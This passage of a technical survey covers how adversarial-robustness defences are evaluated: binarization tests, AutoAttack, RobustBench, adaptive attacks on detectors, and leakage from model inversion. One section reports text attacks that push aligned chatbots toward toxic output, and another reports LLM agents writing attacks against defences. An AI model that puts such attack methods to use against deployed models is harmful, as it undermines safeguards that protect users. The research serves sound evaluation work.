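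They compared their detector favourably with an earlier one that used a second neural network, pointing out that an attacker could fool both of its networks at once. But the attack in their own evaluation targeted only the classifier, as Zimmermann and colleagues found. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. The scores sum to 0.89, roughly what one would expect if the attack fooled the classifier nine times in ten but had no influence on whether the detector flagged the input.

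Zimmermann and colleagues built a PGD attack that raises the classifier's loss while making the image's internal features resemble those of a harmless reference image. The detector is likely to accept an input with ordinary features. This attack scored 0.99 on the test and reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%, with the detector set to reject 5% of unaltered images.

### Two flawed evaluations that passed

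The mixed-precision ensemble from *EMPIR* (Sen et al., 2020) passed the test with a perfect score although its evaluation was wrong. The attack algorithm worked, but the evaluation code gave it the label that the model predicted for the original image instead of the true label.

Using the model's prediction in place of the true label makes no difference for images that the model classifies correctly. For an image it gets wrong, the attack pushes the prediction away from the wrong label and sometimes lands on the right one. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. The attack breaks 70 of those 80 and accidentally corrects 10 of the other 20. The evaluator then reports 20% robust accuracy, but the true figure is at most 10%. Evaluators can avoid this error by counting every image that the model misclassifies before the attack as broken, since an unchanged image is always within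 the perturbation budget.

The binarization test cannot detect this mistake, because the new classifier always labels the original image correctly, so the predicted label and the true label are the same. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the error to an integration bug in software, where a correct function receives the wrong input.

Feature scattering was the other defence whose flawed evaluation passed, but the test was too easy. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not reduce this rate further, even with 9,999 inner points instead of 999. They suspect that many more inner points might make the test hard enough. They also advise comparing the attack with random search, and by that standard this result is better described as inconclusive than as a pass.

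### Attacks that failed the test but broke the defence

Four improved attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of the defences they targeted but still scored below 0.95. For three of them, a better attack probably exists. Tramèr and colleagues had said that their attack on mixup inference could be improved further. The attacks on restricted hidden space and adversarial interpolation came from AutoAttack and were not adapted to either defence. FAB was a stronger attack on restricted hidden space, where it achieved a perfect score and reduced accuracy to 0.71%.

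The honeypot detector of Shan and colleagues is a harder case. They deliberately train weaknesses into the network for attacks to find first, and the detector recognises the activation patterns that these attacks produce. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) broke it in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They explain that attacks on detectors usually minimise a weighted sum of two losses and often overshoot on one of them. For instance, the detector may score an image as extremely normal while the classifier still labels it correctly.

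Their attack pursues one goal at a time. It works on the classifier until the label changes and then on the detector. In one version, it also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. If $L$ is the classifier's loss for the attacker's chosen label and $g$ the detector's score, both of which the attacker wants to lower, the step on the classifier follows

$$\nabla L - \frac{\langle \nabla L, \nabla g \rangle}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g,$$

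which is perpendicular to the detector's gradient. At a budget of 0.01, with the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images, the success rate rose from the 2% originally reported to 100%.

Zimmermann and colleagues take this attack's imperfect test score as a hint that a stronger attack exists. However, a stronger attack cannot improve on one that always succeeds against the defence at that setting. The planted example may have been harder to find than the defence's own adversarial examples, a risk they describe for tests that are too hard.

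### What a pass establishes

The paper calls passing the test a necessary condition for a trustworthy evaluation and says only that an attack that passes "might be powerful enough". The project page of Zimmermann and colleagues goes further, describing a pass as "compelling evidence" of sufficient power. The more cautious wording fits the results better, because two of the eleven passes in the table belong to flawed evaluations.

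That proportion does not apply to new papers, because all thirteen original evaluations were flawed. The study included no sound evaluation of a robust model, such as an adversarially trained one, so it does not show how often the test would wrongly flag such an evaluation. Pintor and colleagues did include such a control when they tested their passive indicators. Unlike those indicators, however, the binarization test also works for attacks that use no gradients.

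The new readout has only two classes, so the test can miss some problems. The gradient traps that Xia and colleagues described cannot occur with two classes, so an attack that would get stuck in one on the real model can still pass. The test also cannot show whether an attack chooses its target classes well, since there is only one wrong class. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss needs three logits, so an attack that uses it must switch to another loss for the test.

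A failure is more informative than a pass, but it does not identify the fault. For Sarkar and colleagues' defence, the score of 0.04 showed that something was wrong, but finding the fault required inspecting the code.

### Known solutions for text attacks

The most substantial later use of the idea is in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), which tried two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on chatbots. The attacks could insert up to 30 tokens (short pieces of text) and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase. On Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded in 6% to 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%, which could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak.

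To find out which, the study gave the attacks tasks with known solutions. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas et al., 2023) introduced this method, which requires no changes to the model. The evaluator first finds a solution by brute force and then checks whether the attack can find one in the same search space.

For example, almost any text before "Barack" leads a language model to continue with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" the likely continuation is a closing bracket. The study tried up to a million token sequences in front of each piece of text and chose the rarest continuation as the goal. About one sequence in a million produced that continuation, and the attack then had to find one that did.

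| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

All these tasks used GPT-2, a small model that is easier to attack than an aligned chatbot. The attacks were therefore too weak for their failure on Vicuna to count as evidence of robustness. According to the study, ARCA and GBDA largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for, but controlling a model's output from a distance is harder. The study's attacks on chatbots that accept images, where gradients are available for every pixel, succeeded every time.

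This version of the test avoids the doubts about an artificial readout, because the solutions belong to the real model. But it works only when the search space is small enough for brute force to find a solution, which rules out most image classifiers.

### Limited uptake

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, approaches the same problem by comparing attacks under equal conditions. It attributes unreliable comparisons to mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets, and offers a benchmark called AttackBench. A good ranking on AttackBench helps an evaluator choose an attack, but it cannot guarantee that the attack suits a new defence, which the binarization test examines.

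Zimmermann and colleagues hoped that tests like theirs would become a standard part of evaluations, and that designers of unusual defences would write their own. This does not seem to have happened. In April 2025, Zimmermann and colleagues' public code had 18 stars and 3 forks on GitHub. These counts are a weak measure of adoption, but they are low for a method meant for general use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) justifies its robustness measurements with the 2019 checklist and AutoAttack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) presents AutoAttack as the standard tool.

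## Can one standard set of attacks serve for every defence?

Designers usually evaluate their own defences and choose the attacks and settings. A fixed set of attacks would remove that choice. Croce and Hein argue for one because even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines sometimes evaluated their defences poorly. Croce and Hein attribute this to the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each new defence. They propose AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Others argue that a strong attack has to fit the defence, so no fixed set can be enough.

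### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, makes one untargeted run with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD then uses the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which still works when the logits are very large. It targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
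- FAB targets nine classes too, but it looks for the smallest change that alters the label, not the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack is a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries per image and uses no gradients.

The first three take 100 steps per run. Croce and Hein chose attacks that work differently because each fails badly on some models. The table shows the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under each attack alone, at a budget of about 8/255.

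| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% | 68.7% |
| A network by Pang and colleagues | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
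| A network by Chan and colleagues | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a percentage point, so any one of them would have been enough. On the third, an evaluator who used only the cross-entropy loss would have measured almost 90% robust accuracy, when the network's robust accuracy is zero. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB failed on every image, and the gradient-free Square Attack did best.

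Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models and 9 randomised ones, from 35 papers. For all but one of the deterministic models, it reduced accuracy below the figure reported in the original paper. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original result, which came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

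For the randomised models, they averaged 20 gradients at every step and left out FAB, because it returns images right at the boundary between two classes, where a little randomness is likely to restore the correct label. Accuracy fell below the reported figure for all nine models, and by more than 10 points for seven.

Most of these papers had appeared at leading conferences, so a fixed set of attacks would have corrected many published claims with little effort. However, Croce and Hein present AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

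### What RobustBench leaves out

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers evaluated with AutoAttack. They run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on figures from the defences' designers. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still described RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness.

The ranking excludes three kinds of classifier on which the standard attacks are unreliable:

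- **Models whose input gradients are generally zero**, for example because they round the input. Gradient attacks fail on them, and gradient-free attacks tend to be weaker. BPDA can work, but someone has to choose a suitable stand-in for each defence, which is hard to standardise.
- **Models that make random choices.** Averaging gradients often helps but is not always enough. Robust accuracy also needs a different definition when the same image can get different labels on different runs.
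- **Models that run an optimisation loop on each input.** Differentiating through the loop is difficult or very expensive, and evaluators usually need losses written for the particular defence.

Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences of these kinds often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They accept that the rules may bias the ranking, and that randomness can be useful, for instance in defences with mathematical guarantees. They prefer a reliable ranking to one open to every defence, and promise to relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears.

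The rules are sensible for a ranking, but they support much of the case against a universal test. They exclude thermometer encoding, most diffusion purifiers and CLIPure, the kinds of defence whose evaluations have most often been flawed.

For the models that remain, AutoAttack seems close to the best that known attacks can do. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy reported for each model. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, that figure was at most 0.06 points below AutoAttack's. But all three comparisons added the same extra attack, so they do not rule out a much better attack of another kind.

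### What a warning can do

The k-winners-take-all network met all three of RobustBench's conditions, but AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks. When they reran it from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues used their averaging attack to reduce the accuracy of an adversarially trained network of this kind to 0.16%.

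Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the gradient-based attacks do. This automates the check for one of the older warning signs, a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one. When Croce and colleagues described the warning, k-winners-take-all was the only entry on their ranking that triggered it.

The warning does not prove that a model masks its gradients. Croce and Hein found that Square Attack was about as strong as, or stronger than, each of the other three attacks on all nine handwritten-digit models. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network to 88.56%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it to 90.57%. The warning would probably appear for such networks, although adversarial training is the defence that has held up best.

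A less sensitive threshold can miss masking instead. *Auto-ART*, an automated testing framework from April 2026, also checks for masking before its main attacks. One check compares white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15. If this means 15 percentage points, the check would miss the k-winners-take-all network, where the gap was between 10 and 14 points. *Auto-ART*'s other checks might catch it.

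### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

The main evidence against a standard test comes from a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues. They report that designers tested almost no defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether this had made newer defences more robust, they attacked thirteen from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and greatly reduced the accuracy of all thirteen.

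The attacks needed no new techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that had broken some earlier defence, without working out how to change it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this happened partly because earlier attack papers usually described only the final, successful attack and not how anyone had found it. They therefore also recorded their own first hypotheses and failed attempts. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other one did not reply.

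Besides a general preference for simple attacks, they list six recurring themes. The table counts the defences to which they assign each one.

| Theme | Defences |
|---|---|
| Attack the complete defence, or something very close to it | 7 |
| Find the parts that matter and concentrate on them | 6 |
| Choose an objective that makes the attack easier | 6 |
| Make sure that a higher loss really means a better attack | 5 |
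| Try different search methods on the same loss | 5 |
| Use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training | 3 |

No theme covers much more than half of the defences, and the right choice depended on the details of each defence. For instance, a classifier by Li and colleagues combines three networks and computes four scores for every class from random samples. The attacks in the original paper failed to reduce its accuracy on digits to zero even with a perturbation budget of 0.5, a sign that the attacks were flawed.

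Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes with a few thousand restarts, and accuracy fell below 50%. They then noticed that the classifier's scores varied so much from run to run that it mislabelled some unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier made a mistake. Using more random samples would fix this weakness but make classification slower. An evaluator who looked only at the final accuracy could have mistaken the random errors for successful adversarial changes.

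From such cases, Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defence.

### A detector that recognises standard attacks

The loss is the hardest part of an attack to standardise, because a better search does not fix a wrong objective. For example, the "Odds are Odd" detector, which Roth and colleagues proposed in 2019, relies on the assumption that random noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images.

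Let $y$ be the class that the model predicts for an image $x$, and $i$ any other class. The detector adds noise δ to the image many times and measures how much the lead of $y$ over $i$ shrinks on average:

$$D_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{\text{lead without noise}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\big]}_{\text{average lead with noise}}.$$

It rejects the image if this drop exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. Roth and colleagues reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

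These invented numbers, with a threshold of 2, show how different attacks fare:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 6 | 5 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD | 20 | 8 | 12 | Rejected |
| Attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | Rejected |
| PGD, averaged over the noise | 25 | 18 | 7 | Rejected |
| Attack that imitates an ordinary image | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | Accepted |

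PGD makes the model as confident as possible in a wrong class, so that class starts with an abnormally large lead over the others. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can change the label back. Roth and colleagues had also tried PGD with expectation over transformation, which averages over the detector's noise. This makes the wrong label more stable under noise but leaves the lead abnormally large.

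More steps or restarts would not have helped PGD, because a higher loss means a larger lead, which makes the image easier to detect. A successful attack must find an image that the model mislabels but that has an ordinary lead and an ordinary response to noise.

Tramèr and colleagues got this by copying a real image. They picked an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and looked for a permitted change that gave the attacked image $x'$ the same logits:

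$$\min_{x'} \; \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

The attack, which they call logit matching, fooled the classifier every time. The detector flagged 17% of the attack images with one kind of noise and 10% with ten. When they averaged the same objective over the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags ordinary images. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over the noise, but that was not enough because they used the wrong objective.

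Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the detector would work with an adversarially trained classifier. Logits are hard to match on such a network, so the attack would probably fail in its present form.

AutoAttack would be a poor test of this detector because its attacks are not optimised to avoid detection. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss favours very confident mistakes, and FAB returns images close to the decision boundary. The detector is designed to detect both kinds of image.

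### Where the standard set still overestimates robustness

AutoAttack failed more badly on the randomised ensemble of Boytsov and colleagues, which appeared more than 90% accurate until an adaptive attack largely broke it. The ensemble would not have qualified for RobustBench, but anyone can run AutoAttack on a randomised model, as Boytsov and colleagues did without knowing that it could fail.

AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness, but the warning is described as easy to miss. The version recommended for randomised models contains only gradient-based attacks, so it has no protection against masked gradients. Adding Square Attack back would not solve the problem for this ensemble, which resisted that attack too.

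A model can even be random by accident. Some PyTorch networks switch units off at random during training, and they keep doing so during the attack if the evaluator forgets to change them from training mode to evaluation mode.

A standard attack is also subject to any fault in the code around it, such as the unfrozen batch statistics in the evaluation of Sarkar and colleagues' defence.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) tries to improve the fixed set by using a program to choose the combination of attacks, which Croce and Hein had chosen by hand. The program builds its combinations from AutoAttack's four attacks, so it may find one that is stronger or needs less compute, but it cannot write a new loss for a detector.

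AutoAttack is good at exposing weak PGD settings, saturated losses and a reliance on one kind of search. It reliably compares adversarially trained networks that are deterministic and differentiable. A poor result under AutoAttack is enough to refute a new defence's claim, but an unusual defence that does well still needs further evaluation with adaptive attacks.

### Comparing attacks under equal conditions

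Choosing a set of attacks, standard or adaptive, requires knowing which attacks are strong. Papers that propose attacks are an unreliable guide, because the conditions under which they compare new attacks with older ones vary from paper to paper. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 20 attacks under common rules, testing 102 implementations and more than 800 configurations in total.

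AttackBench counts every forward and backward pass through the model and stops an attack when it has used up its budget. An equal limit on steps would be unfair, because some attacks evaluate the model several times per step or restart internally. AttackBench also saves the best adversarial example found during the run, so an implementation that returns only its last point is not penalised.

The benchmark scores an attack by how close its changes come to the smallest that any attack in the collection found. Let $A_a$ be the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget for attack $a$, and $A_*$ the area if an evaluator takes the best attack for each image. With ρ as the accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ as the budget at which the best attacks together break every image, the score is

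$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known successful changes are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. The area $A_*$ is then their average, 2.5, and $\varepsilon_0$ is 4. An attack that needs 2, 2 and 4 units for the first three images and fails on the last has an area of 3, because a failure counts as 4. Its score is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 67%. An overall score averages this figure over several models, to avoid favouring an attack that suits one of them.

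A 2025 summary by Cinà and colleagues reports that only a few attacks did consistently well on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Auto-PGD was one of them, though it needed more computation than some other attacks.

An attack's score depended heavily on its implementation. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library, AdvLib, and 26% in another, ART. Gaps like this often came from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. The benchmark also uncovered five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. A paper that reports only that it used "Auto-PGD" therefore omits important details, and two evaluators who follow the same standard may be running different tests.

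AttackBench scores each attack relative to the attacks in its collection, so if all of them fail on a model that masks its gradients, the least bad one still gets a high score.

### Can AI systems do the adaptive work?

When Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, the available automated attacks were fixed programs. A language model that can read a defence's code, write an attack and revise it after each failure is a different kind of automation. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well such systems do.

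They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and picked out 211 suitably varied ones. Most of the code still didn't run after a few hours of work, often because it depended on outdated software. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 defences from a self-study course that implement similar ideas in short, clean code.

The AI system receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

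In March 2025, the best system on the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of 51, or 21%. It got 31 defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and made a single gradient step work on 13, so half of its 40 failures came before any attack began. In the other failures, it either could not get a gradient or had one that did not lead to adversarial examples. It never found the right way to repair obfuscated gradients, which is the part of the task that most needs an adaptive attack.

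Results had improved by the time of the conference version, in which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these success rates:

| System | Course exercises | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of systems | 87% | 37% |

The two models are almost equally good at the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defences, so success on short, clean code poorly predicts success on research code.

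Even a perfect attacker would not score 100%, since some defences are partly robust. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 87.1% to 44.0%, which would not count as a success because it is still just over half the original accuracy. On the other hand, researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, and these may have been in a model's training data. In the March study, giving the model the relevant attack paper did not improve its results much, so there was little sign that this mattered.

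These models are well over a year old, and the best success rate on real defences rose from 21% to 37% between the two versions of the paper, so the figures are best read as a lower limit on what newer systems can do. They already show that some of the work of adapting attacks to defences can be automated.

### The same error in privacy research

Model inversion is an attack on the privacy of training data. For example, an attacker might have a face classifier's weights and a separate network that generates realistic faces. The attacker searches for a generated face that the classifier assigns to a particular person. If the result resembles that person, the classifier has leaked information about its training photographs. As with adversarial examples, a low success rate may mean either that the defence works or that the search was poor.

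Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, point out that papers on such defences often use one attack with its published loss and settings, even when the defence changes the gradients the attack relies on. In October 2026, they reported tests that kept the classifiers and the face generator but replaced the loss and made the learning rate ten times larger.

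One of their two replacement losses is designed to keep its gradient when the classifier is already confident. It is a cross-entropy loss that gives the target person $c$ a weight slightly above 1 and the other $C - 1$ people slightly negative weights. If $p_c$ is the classifier's probability for the target and $o_c$ the corresponding logit, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_c} = p_c - 1.05 + \frac{0.05}{C}.$$

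As $p_c$ approaches 1, the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss goes to zero, but the gradient of this loss stays close to −0.05, so the search can keep improving the face.

The table shows the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier recognised as the right person. The data are from FaceScrub, a set of photographs of public figures. The last column gives the best result from the standard attack and the two modified ones.

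| Defence | Standard attack | Best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% |

Taking the best of three attacks can only raise the measured leakage, but the rise is far too large to come from selection alone. NegLS, which suppresses the gradients the attack uses, appears to be the most private defence in the table under the standard attack, but it leaks more than TL-DMI, MID and RoLSS under the stronger attacks. The standard attack therefore ranked the defences wrongly as well as underestimating their leakage. Across all the FaceScrub results, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59.

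Privacy research also has a measurement problem that adversarial examples mostly avoid. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the attacked model on it, but a second classifier has to judge whether a reconstructed face looks like the right person. Smith and colleagues scored the same reconstructions with an ordinary judge and an adversarially trained one. For one adversarially trained target, the ordinary judge recognised 43.0% of the faces and the adversarially trained judge recognised 90.1%. Smith and colleagues treat neither figure as the true rate, so a reported leakage rate depends on the judge as well as the attack.

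The weak evaluations had also hidden a general link between robustness and leakage. Earlier work on three defences had found that more robust classifiers leaked more, and its formula for this relationship had a fit of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When Smith and colleagues applied the same formula to a wider range of defences and training methods, the fit was only 0.32 under the standard evaluation. It rose to 0.74 with the stronger attacks and the adversarially trained judge. Several defences had mainly made the standard attack fail, which made them seem to protect privacy without making the classifier less robust.
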